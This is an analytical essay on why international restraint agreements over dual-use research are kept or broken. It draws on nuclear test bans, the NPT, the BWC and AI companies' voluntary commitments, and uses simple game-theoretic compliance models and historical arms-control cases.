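# Why agreements to restrain dual-use research are kept or broken: nuclear, biological and AI cases

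## Restraint agreements and the choice to comply or cheat

Dual-use research is research whose results or materials serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Enriched uranium can fuel power stations and, if enriched further, form the core of a bomb. An experiment that helps a virus spread between mammals can show health officials which strains to watch for, but it can also give someone a more dangerous virus. Since the early Cold War, states, and later research funders, scientists and AI companies, have promised one another not to do some of this work. Here, a restraint agreement means any promise by two or more parties, binding or voluntary, not to do some research or build some capability. Some of these agreements have lasted for half a century, while others were secretly broken within a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a large biological weapons programme while it was a party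 to the treaty that banned such weapons.

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses a narrower definition. Its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines dual-use research as research done for peaceful purposes that someone could deliberately misuse to endanger health or the environment. A separate label, dual-use research of concern, covers work that would need little or no modification to do harm. Its glossary also defines gain-of-function research as any work that gives an organism new traits or strengthens existing ones. The dispute is over a small part of that work, the experiments likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. WHO assumes a peaceful purpose, which makes sense in a guide for laboratories. Between rival states the purpose is usually in doubt, so the wider definition is better for comparing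 agreements.

### What the agreements forbid

Dual-use work is hard to ban, as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) shows. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to manufacture or acquire them, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Article IV affirms every party's "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, including through research. A state can therefore build much of what a bomb requires without breaking the treaty, as long as its nuclear material stays under inspection and its purpose stays peaceful. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) also leaves room for dual-use work. Its central article forbids developing and producing biological agents that have no peaceful justification, but does not mention research. Rules for individual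 laboratories are even less clear. No international standard yet exists for weighing the risks and benefits of such work, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026).

| Agreement | Who is bound | What is forbidden | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (in force 1970) | 191 states, five of them as recognised nuclear-weapon states | For the rest, making or acquiring nuclear explosives; for the five, passing them on or helping others get them | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in states without nuclear weapons | No penalty in the treaty; the IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions |
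| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | States that joined | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Each party, by its own means | No penalty in the treaty |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT, 1996) | 179 states have ratified, but the treaty is not in force | All nuclear explosions, including underground | A global network of monitoring stations; on-site inspections only after entry into force | For now, whatever other states choose to do |
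| BWC (in force 1975) | Almost all states | Developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents without a peaceful justification, and weapons to deliver them | No inspectorate; states exchange annual declarations | No fixed penalty; a state can complain to the Security Council |
| Recombinant-DNA moratorium (1974) | Molecular biologists, at the request of a US National Academy of Sciences committee | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment, involving toxin or drug-resistance genes and DNA from tumour or other animal viruses | Colleagues, informally | Standing in the profession |
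| US gain-of-function funding limits (since 2014, with changing terms) | Researchers and institutions that take federal money | Specified experiments that could make dangerous pathogens worse | Funding agencies and the institutions themselves | Loss of the grant; under a 2025 order, up to five years without federal life-science grants |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Companies that sign, such as the sixteen that first joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 | Developing or deploying a model whose severe risks the company cannot keep below thresholds it sets | Mainly the company, sometimes with outside testers | No legal penalty in the promise; reputation |

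There is little in the last column because, apart from the American funding rules, none of these agreements attaches a fixed penalty to a breach. The NPT even lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The consequences of a breach depend mostly on how the other parties choose to respond, and they do not always agree. In May 2026 the NPT's members ended their review conference without a final document, for the third review in a row, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026). An agreement with many members can also still lack the states of most concern. Israel, India and Pakistan all have nuclear weapons, but they are outside the treaty, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) points out.

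"Who checks" also covers three different tasks. Monitoring is collecting information on what a party does, verification is using that information to judge whether the party complies, and enforcement is penalizing a party found to have cheated. More than 90% of the CTBT's 337 planned monitoring facilities are running, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT"), an explainer from the Russian newspaper Kommersant. But the treaty can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Until all nine states ratify, nobody has a right under the treaty to send inspectors to a suspected test site.

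The Korea Times reports that President Donald Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, and that both deny it. IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, judges in its article *30 years later* (2026) that all signatories, which include Russia and China, comply. Monitoring stations alone may not settle a dispute about a very small explosion.

### Compliance is not effectiveness

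Compliance means doing what the agreement requires, whatever the reason for doing it. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, contrasts this with effectiveness, the observable and desired change in behaviour that a rule brings about. His best example is whaling. For most of their history the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so compliance looked nearly perfect and the treaties changed almost nothing. (Even the compliance was partly an illusion, since evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures.)

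Speed limits show the reverse, since most drivers break them but the limits still hold speeds down. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first months, although some of that increase came from out-of-state drivers. Judging a rule's effect requires comparing what people do under it with what they would have done without it, and for treaties that comparison is nearly always hypothetical.

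States write the rules that bind them, and Raustiala notes that they can guarantee their own compliance by setting a low standard. He says the NPT obliges many states to do what they are already doing. The number of states that comply is therefore weak evidence of how much the treaty restrains them.

The effects of the test bans are harder to judge. After 1963 the nuclear powers kept testing underground to develop new weapons, as IPPNW recounts, so a party could comply fully and still improve its arsenal. The 1963 treaty was also a response to protests against the health and environmental effects of testing, and it did much more to address those concerns. According to a Korea Times report on a UN meeting, there have been more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. It is uncertain how much of this decline the CTBT, the later ban, caused, because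 the Soviet Union and the United States had both stopped testing some years before it existed, and the states known to have tested since it opened for signature (India, Pakistan and North Korea) never signed.

Arguments like Raustiala's led some scholars to give up on measuring compliance. Putnam (2019), in a draft chapter, calls this an over-correction that makes it harder to observe how law affects behaviour. She has a point, at least for agreements on dangerous research, where a single secret violation can matter more than the average conduct of all the other parties. However, an agreement that held is evidence about the causes of compliance only if some party stood to gain by breaking it, so promises that required no sacrifice deserve little weight.

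### When compliance pays

A simple model makes "stood to gain" precise. Suppose the same parties choose whether to comply or cheat in one period after another, which game theorists call a repeated game. Each party earns R per period if all comply. A party that cheats earns T, which is more than R, until the others discover the cheating. Restraint then ends for good, and everyone earns P per period, which is less than R because an open race is expensive and dangerous. The expense alone is large, with military spending in 2016 at about 2.2% of world production (Coe and Vaynman 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*).

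The last two numbers in the model are q, the chance that the others find the cheating in any one period, and d, the weight that the party puts on the next period. With d = 0.9, a payoff one period away counts for nine-tenths of the same payoff now. A low d can stand for impatience, as in a government that expects to lose office, or for a belief that the agreement may collapse regardless of what the party does.

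Permanent compliance is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R / (1 − d). Call the value of permanent cheating V. The cheater collects T now. In the next period it is either still undiscovered, with probability 1 − q, and faces the same prospects as before, or it has lost the agreement, with probability q, and earns P from then on:

V = T + d × [(1 − q) × V + q × P / (1 − d)]

Solving for V and requiring that R / (1 − d) be at least as large gives the condition for compliance:

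**d × q × (R − P) ≥ (1 − d) × (T − R)**

The right side contains the extra gain from a period of undetected cheating, T − R, and the left side contains the loss from discovery, R − P, scaled by the chance of discovery. The factors d and 1 − d appear because the gain comes now, while the loss comes later and lasts. The same inequality applies to a party that considers cheating once and then returning to compliance.

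If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the temptation and the loss are both 2, so they cancel and the condition becomes q ≥ (1 − d) / d. With d = 0.9, a detection chance of one in nine (about 11%) per period is enough to deter cheating. At that chance, complying and cheating are each worth 30. If the chance falls to 5%, cheating is worth about 37.6 and the party cheats; at 20%, it is worth about 24.3 and the party complies. With d = 0.5, detection must be certain. For any lower d, even certain detection fails to deter cheating, because the loss comes too late to outweigh the immediate gain.

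These payoffs are illustrative. Nobody has measured T for a secret weapons programme, and the units are arbitrary. The required detection chance depends on the ratio of T − R to R − P, so doubling T − R while R − P stays the same doubles the required chance. The length of a period also matters. At an 11% chance of detection per year, cheating goes on for nine years on average before anyone finds it. That rate may be tolerable for a slow programme and useless against one that can finish in two years.

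The last point exposes a weakness in the model, which treats the gain from cheating as income that stops when the cheating is discovered. In practice, a cheater can keep the results of its research. For a state that already has a working bomb when the inspectors find out, or a company that already has the better AI model, P may be no lower than R. The left side of the inequality is then zero or negative, and the threat to end the agreement does not deter cheating.

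Coe and Vaynman build this possibility into their own model. One state may invest in arms in secret, and the other can reward it for abstaining with a better settlement of their quarrels. They show that a deal without inspections is possible if and only if

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (W − V) − k

Here δ corresponds to d above, and τ is the chance that the watching state's own intelligence detects the investment. The investment costs k and produces new weapons with probability λ in each period. W is what a conflict would be worth to the cheater once it has those weapons, and V is what it would get if the deal collapsed before then. S is the surplus from the deal, the value that both sides save by avoiding arming and conflict. As in the simple version, the expected penalty is on the left and the temptation is on the right.

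In this version, the two sides can bargain over the reward for compliance. The watching state can offer up to the whole surplus S, so a deal can survive poor detection if both sides value peace enough. λ appears on the left because the model assumes that everyone learns at once when the cheater succeeds. That assumption is reasonable for a bomb that a state wants to bargain with, but less so for a laboratory result, which can stay secret for years. Both models also assume that a party that complies is never falsely suspected, which overstates how accurate inspections are.

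The simple inequality can accommodate the main explanations of why some agreements hold. The monitoring explanation concerns q, since inspectors, satellites and informants deter cheating by making it more likely that someone will detect it in time. Explanations based on interests and punishment hold that agreements last where the forbidden capability brings little advantage, which lowers T, or where sanctions and retaliation lower P. Other writers focus on who bears the harm. A leaked virus may infect the cheater's own population, and any damage the cheater suffers this way reduces T without anyone having to impose a penalty. Another explanation is that rules, norms and professional ties can change what parties want, so that a biologist who would be ashamed to break a moratorium never values the forbidden experiment at 5.

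## The view that compliance depends on monitoring

A government can show that it is not building a weapon by letting foreign inspectors go wherever they like. Coe and Vaynman argue that if secrecy were the only obstacle to an agreement, rivals would open their bases and laboratories to each other and save the cost of an arms race. Rivals seldom do so, they argue, because an inspector who can see whether a state is cheating also sees other things that an enemy could use in a war. In terms of the inequality above, the parties can nearly always raise q, but often only by exposing more than the inspected state will accept.

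### The price of being inspected

Coe and Vaynman call a deal closed when the watching state relies on its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages. In an open deal, the other state helps by admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or reporting its activities, which raises the chance of detection, τ.

The game repeats the same steps in each period. The watching state either acts against its rival (by attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces) or offers to settle their disputes. The rival chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer, then secretly decides whether to invest in new weapons. At the start of the next period, the watching state receives a signal that may reveal the investment, and it chooses again.

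An open deal has to meet two requirements. The first is essentially the inequality for a deal without inspections, with the higher τ put in. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement, and it sets a minimum level of openness. Their security requirement sets a maximum. Slightly rearranged, it is:

**A(τ) + λ × W + (1 − λ) × V − k / δ ≤ 1 / (1 − δ)**

A(τ) is the value of a conflict to the monitoring state if it attacks while the inspected state is open to inspection at level τ. The other terms on the left add up to what the inspected state could expect if it expelled the inspectors and started to arm. The right side is the value of everything in dispute, counted as 1 per period. If the two states' alternatives to the deal are together worth more than the right side, no settlement can satisfy both, and one of them will break it.

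Suppose, again with invented numbers, that δ = 0.9, so that everything in dispute is worth 10. Trying to arm lowers a state's payoff by 0.1 per period and succeeds one time in ten, with W = 6 and V = 2.3. Expelling the inspectors and arming is then worth about 2.6, which leaves at most 7.4 for the watching state. The deal can therefore survive inspections that raise the value of an attack from 5 to 7, but not inspections that raise it to 8.

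In the model, A(τ) stays flat if inspections reveal nothing of military use, and some deal is then always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of cheating at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so it loses nothing by signing. If A(τ) rises steeply, there may be no level of openness that reassures one side and is safe for the other.

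How much intrusion monitoring requires depends on what the agreement forbids and where the work happens. Plants that make fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for a bomb) are large, few and slow. Turning the material into a weapon takes little space, could happen at many military bases, and resembles ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors can therefore monitor a ban on production with far less intrusion than a ban on weaponisation, which helps explain why IAEA safeguards concentrate on nuclear material.

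### Iraq, warships and missiles

Iraq shows how a state can comply and still obstruct its inspectors. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still blocked UN inspectors from Saddam Hussein's palaces and from the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, cite captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

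Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings support the claim about inspections much better than the claim about the war. A government trying to overthrow Saddam might have kept trying even if his factories were making no banned weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one. The Washington (1922) and London (1930) naval treaties therefore required no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen,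 and France would then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it against Germany.

Coe and Vaynman treat the Allied inspections in Germany after 1919 as proof that inspections could have worked. But Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, cite the historian Richard Shuster, who found that the inspectors struggled to tell military from civilian machinery and that one German firm made artillery under the guise of railway work.

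The superpowers understood the problem early. A CIA report of 1951, which Coe and Vaynman quote in their appendix, warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less able to hide its weapons but would also expose more American secrets. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". It then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American plants that worked on stealth aircraft and radar. (Officials called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, since Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see a breakfast-cereal factory.)

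The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty used a narrower method. American inspectors watched the gate of one Soviet missile factory with an X-ray sensor, which measured the second stage of each missile that left. They could then tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 without opening the canister, and they learned little else. The trade-off between verifying compliance and revealing secrets is therefore partly an engineering problem, and its severity can change with the technology.

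Coe and Vaynman also compare two earlier negotiations. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when Washington demanded inspections and Moscow refused them. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers without inspectors. They credit this agreement to spy satellites, which could reliably count launchers but not the missiles themselves. But they note in an appendix that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which gave Moscow a reason to refuse even a perfectly verifiable deal.

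### Which technologies can be inspected

Vaynman and Volpe explain the same two negotiations differently. American satellites were photographing Soviet launch facilities in the early 1960s, but military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles had moved into hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stayed at well-known launch centres. Analysts could now tell them apart, partly because cameras had improved and partly because the missiles and rockets had become more distinct.

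Vaynman and Volpe use "distinguishability" to mean how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian uses. When distinguishability is low, an agreement needs more monitoring. Their other dimension, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes each inspection riskier for the inspected state, because the inspector sees more that has nothing to do with the agreement. *Dual Use Deception* combines the two dimensions as follows.

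| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Best prospects. Little extra monitoring needed, and it reveals little else. Example: long-range rockets since 1970 | Modest prospects. Intrusive inspections needed, but states can tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology |
| **High integration** | Modest prospects. Inspections are risky, but states can often rely on their own intelligence or restrict access. Example: warships | Worst prospects, a "dead zone". Intrusive inspections needed, and states cannot tolerate them. Example: cyber weapons |

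The two difficulties in the last cell make each other worse. Inspections must go deeper when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but deeper inspections of a highly integrated technology are dangerous because they can reveal other systems. Anti-satellite weapons are an example, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Between 1978 and 1989 the superpowers tried three times to limit such weapons and failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the United States could not find a way to prove it harmless. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could disclose too much about other American space systems.

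To test the theory more widely, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. They split some by period, which gave 29 cases. They judged distinguishability by physical properties, the overlap between military and civilian development, patterns of deployment, and how quickly civilian equipment could be converted to military use. They judged integration by the range of uses and the cost per unit, scoring the armed forces and the civilian economy separately. They used a codebook to guide these judgements, but each overall score was either high or low.

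Only two cases fell in the most favourable cell, long-range rockets after 1970 and space technology before 1970, and both produced agreements. The worst cell held five cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, later space technology and modern biotechnology. Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the BWC, which has no inspections. In six cases, military uses were hard to distinguish from civilian ones but the technology was not widely used, and states reached agreements in three of them, on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons. In the other sixteen, mostly conventional weapons, military uses were easy to distinguish but the technology was widely used. States agreed to some limits in many of these cases, often relying only on their own intelligence to monitor compliance.

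The pattern fits the theory, but each cell contains few cases, and Vaynman and Volpe both proposed the theory and did the scoring. Their placement of chemical technology matters a great deal. It has the same mixed profile as modern biotechnology, with few military uses and a great many civilian ones, yet they put biotechnology in the worst cell and chemical technology in the milder one. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an inspection system, so if they had put chemical technology in the worst cell too, that cell would contain a prominent counterexample.

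They also excluded components and means of production, such as semiconductors and high-performance computers, although both would rate as hard to distinguish and highly integrated in their appendix. Nobody had seriously tried to limit these technologies, so counting them as failures would have made the theory look better supported than it was. The exclusion is sensible, but it means the dataset cannot be used to directly test measures such as inspections of the computing clusters that train AI models.

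### The nuclear test bans

A nuclear test is an experiment, so a test ban restrains research directly. Even within this one technology, distinguishability can vary widely. A large explosion in the atmosphere is unmistakable, but a small one underground can look like an earthquake or a mining blast.

In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated a treaty in Geneva. Only their public statements bound them, and there were no inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. The pause lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a series of more than fifty tests, shortly after announcing that it would resume. The United States followed with an underground test two weeks later.

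Better monitoring would hardly have saved this moratorium. Other countries could detect atmospheric explosions without entering Soviet territory, and the Soviet government had announced that it would resume testing. Inspectors might have noticed the preparations, which must have taken months, but they could not have made the Soviet government want to continue the moratorium.

Underground tests were hard to monitor because seismometers could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Coe and Vaynman recount that Soviet negotiators called mandatory visits espionage. According to a 1963 American government assessment, Moscow mainly worried that inspectors might find targets for a nuclear strike.

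By early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered up to three inspections a year. The United States had reduced its demand from about twenty to seven and would go no lower. That summer the two sides and Britain settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which did not ban underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspectors.

The gap between three and seven inspections a year does not fit the trade-off neatly, because a state that could tolerate three could probably have tolerated seven. President Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators doubted that even seven inspections would catch a cheater. Coe and Vaynman reply that such domestic disputes are disagreements about how likely and how serious cheating would be. If inspections had carried no security risk, both governments could have accepted the number that the most suspicious senator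 wanted. That is a fair reply, but it is hard to rule out the simpler explanation that both militaries wanted to go on testing underground and the failure to agree on inspections let them.

Weak monitoring can also make an innocent state look guilty, which the models above leave out. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons (the explosive force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT). According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, arguments over whether the Soviets were cheating still held up the treaty in the US Senate during the Reagan administration. The trouble was partly that seismic waves travel more efficiently through the rock under the main Soviet test site than through the rock under the Nevada site, so formulas based on Nevada overstated Soviet yields. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site, and the treaty took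 effect in 1990.

The CTBT's monitoring network largely avoids the trade-off. Its stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. The stations are at agreed sites and share their data with all members, so they can reveal an explosion while exposing few other military secrets. The network was still incomplete in 2006 when it detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which was probably smaller than one kiloton.

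Much smaller tests are harder to detect. A tester can muffle a blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. In October 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the United States had imitated such a test with ordinary explosives to get better at spotting the kind of secret test that China has allegedly carried out. The CTBT allows subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. From outside, the preparations for one can look much like those for a tiny nuclear explosion. An observer might therefore need access to the test site to tell the two apart.

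This uncertainty matters more now that governments are threatening to test again. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, without making clear whether he meant nuclear explosions. Russia made a similar threat. At the end of August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any resumption could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race, The Korea Times reported. According to Kommersant, Washington's approach has also put in doubt the voluntary moratorium that the largest nuclear powers have kept since the 1990s. The network has neither produced conclusive proof of the secret Russian or Chinese tests that Trump alleges nor reassured Washington that there were none.

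### What monitoring leaves unexplained

The two theories are better at explaining which agreements states can make than which ones they keep. In Coe and Vaynman's model, governments foresee cheating, so they never make a deal that monitoring cannot support. Yet governments have signed agreements they could not check, including the BWC. The lack of monitoring explains how some signatories could cheat on these agreements, but not why they wanted to or why others in the same position complied.

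Vaynman and Volpe limit their claim to how technology affects the prospects for an agreement if all else is equal, leaving out the balance of power and domestic politics. In the actual cases, all else was rarely equal. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the naval treaties met the transparency requirement, yet Germany and Japan abandoned their limits in the 1930s after political changes at home. Neither that breakdown nor the Soviet return to testing in 1961 depended on hiding the final decision.

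Coe and Vaynman assume a shared interest in restraint, since in their model a deal always produces a surplus and monitoring only has to protect it. But a government may think it would win the race, or that it needs the forbidden experiment more than it fears a rival doing the same. It then values an unrestrained race (P) at least as much as mutual restraint (R), and even certain detection will not make it comply.

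## The view that compliance depends on interests and punishment

On this view, governments keep promises that demand little of them whether or not anyone is watching, but keep demanding ones only when they fear the response to a violation. Detection therefore does not deter violations unless it has consequences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outward. Yet in the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 kilometres from the nearest border. American officials had thought such a violation very unlikely because they were almost certain to detect it. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, conclude that the likelihood of detection did not deter Moscow,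 which assumed that it could tolerate the American response.

The United States found the radar in 1983 and refused every compromise until September 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev, after four years in power, agreed to destroy it. Koch and colleagues credit American persistence, but they accept that the Soviet Union might have held out longer without a change of government.

They also studied German rearmament after 1919, Iraq and North Korea. In these cases the violator usually cared far more about cheating than the other parties cared about stopping it. Germany wanted to become a great power again, while by 1927 Britain and France were tired of enforcing the Versailles Treaty. They suggest that this imbalance may be the most important cause of non-compliance. Since they chose only cases in which someone cheated, their study cannot show how often fear of punishment prevented cheating elsewhere.

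### Why high compliance may mean little

Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect everybody to break. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, used this point against scholars who had found that states mostly comply even though punishment is rare. They imagine a school-board member whose district has cut rehearsals. She finds that its orchestras make about as many mistakes in concert as those in a rival district that has kept up its support for music, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

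States may comply at high rates with little enforcement because they will keep any agreement without threats, or because, as Raustiala also warned, they set themselves undemanding rules. To tell these explanations apart, Downs and colleagues looked for a way to measure how difficult each agreement was. They define its "depth of cooperation" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. One can estimate depth by comparing the treaty's limits with the situation when it was signed, or with the earlier trend, though they admit that both estimates are crude.

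The agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) look shallow by this measure. The interim agreement of 1972 froze launchers for long-range land-based missiles at about their existing number but let both sides add missiles on submarines. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. Satellites made the 1972 limits easy to check, which fits the monitoring explanation, but the limits also required little sacrifice.

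A small example shows why deeper agreements need heavier punishment. Two rival governments each run ten weapons projects, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 per period to the government running them. Each project also reduces the rival's payoff by 11. An agreement could ban each side's two least valuable projects, its five least valuable, or all ten. With d = 0.9 and a 5% chance of detection per period, the compliance inequality holds only if the loss from discovery is at least about 2.2 times the gain from cheating.

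| Projects banned on each side | Gain per period from cheating (T − R) | Loss per period if the agreement ends (R − P) | Loss per period needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 19 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 15 | 40 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 55 | 55 | 122.2 |

The threat to end the agreement is enough to protect a ban on two projects or on five. The full ban would benefit both governments most, but to protect it the other side would have to add a penalty worth about 67 per period, perhaps through sanctions. If nobody is willing to impose that penalty, the governments will probably sign one of the weaker bans and comply with it, and their agreement will be counted as a case of compliance.

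Downs and colleagues made the same point with a model of trade in which two countries would each charge 100% tariffs without a treaty. Suspending the treaty for two periods after a violation is enough to protect a tariff cut of 5%, but even suspending it forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. The punishment need not be proportionate or fair, as long as the violator loses at least as much from it as it gained from the violation.

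Their best practical case is oil pollution. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. New rules then required them to carry separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but compliance became almost perfect. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost to the operator of about $20,000 a day. A missing tank is also much easier to spot than a discharge in mid-ocean. The new rules therefore raised both the penalty and the chance of detection, and it is unclear how much each contributed to compliance.

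Two arms treaties are harder for the theory to explain. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a class of missiles, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut the warheads it counted by about 40%, yet neither treaty had formal penalties for cheating. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet political system that had built the missiles no longer existed. That may be right, but they could use the same argument to explain away almost any deep agreement that held. They concede that new technology, prices, ideas and domestic political change have together done more for cooperation than enforcement has.

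### After detection

*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), written before most of these treaties existed, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, developed the argument in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises and updates that article.

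Iklé distinguished military measures that only restore the balance from those that leave the violator worse off. If the victim only rebuilds what it gave up, the violator gains if undetected and is no worse off if caught. Iklé described the violator's outlook as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures would deter better, but the state that imposes them has to make what he called a "double sacrifice", spending more on defence and also risking a faster arms race.

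Democracies have particular trouble making that sacrifice. They need public support, so evidence of cheating has to look authoritative and impartial to voters, who may soon forget it. The government may also have other plans that depend on good relations with the violator. Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and doubted they would work without military measures.

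The Washington Naval Treaty illustrates his point. The British Admiralty rightly believed that a country could hide a new warship's exact weight more easily than the ship itself. Downs and colleagues report that a Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser were each 20% larger than announced. They also cite the battleship Yamato, but Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty system. The United States missed most Japanese violations, and domestic politics made it hard to respond to the ones it knew about.

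Roberts describes another difficulty with treaties that have many members. A violation may threaten only the cheater's neighbours, so distant states have little reason to help punish it. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. Some governments may also find it more convenient to question the evidence than to impose sanctions. Both problems lower the penalty a cheater can expect, even if detection is certain.

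### Enforcement makes the terms matter more

Agreeing on heavier penalties in advance can help, but it can also make an agreement harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models cooperation in two phases. Governments first bargain over which agreement to adopt, then play a repeated game like the one in the opening section. If they care a lot about the future, they are more likely to comply, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms.

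Suppose two governments can choose between an agreement that gives the first 6 per period and the second 4, and another that reverses these payoffs. Neither gets anything until they agree. Let d be the value a government places on a payoff next period, as a fraction of the same payoff now. With d = 0.9, each government's preferred agreement is worth 60 to it and the other agreement 40. A government that expects its rival to give in can wait up to three periods and still do better than if it had accepted the worse terms at once. With d = 0.5, waiting a single period cuts the value of its preferred agreement from 12 to 6, while the other is worth 8 immediately, so it should settle. When d is high, both governments may wait for the other to concede, and the delay can be long.

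Binding limits often favour one party for years. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), an essay on why governments negotiate arms limits, recounts how Britain and the United States imposed a ten-to-six ratio in naval strength on Japan in the naval treaties. A government that expects to be held to such a ratio has good reason to bargain hard over it. If it expects weak enforcement, or plans to cheat, it can be generous in the negotiations. So if an agreement was easy to reach, the parties may not have expected anyone to enforce it.

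### Gray's paradox and the current sceptics

The strategist Colin Gray took this pessimism furthest in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). He argued that the hostility that makes states need arms control also prevents them from achieving it. Friendly states, in his view, could easily agree on limits but do not need them.

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, applies this paradox to the present. He notes that the United States neither wants nor needs arms control agreements with Britain or France, but does want them with Russia and China. He argues that Russia and China are building up their forces to overturn the international order that Washington wants to preserve. In his view, they therefore have no interest in what Americans call stability, and will not agree to meaningful limits or keep them. He supports talking to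 both governments, as long as nobody expects a useful treaty to result.

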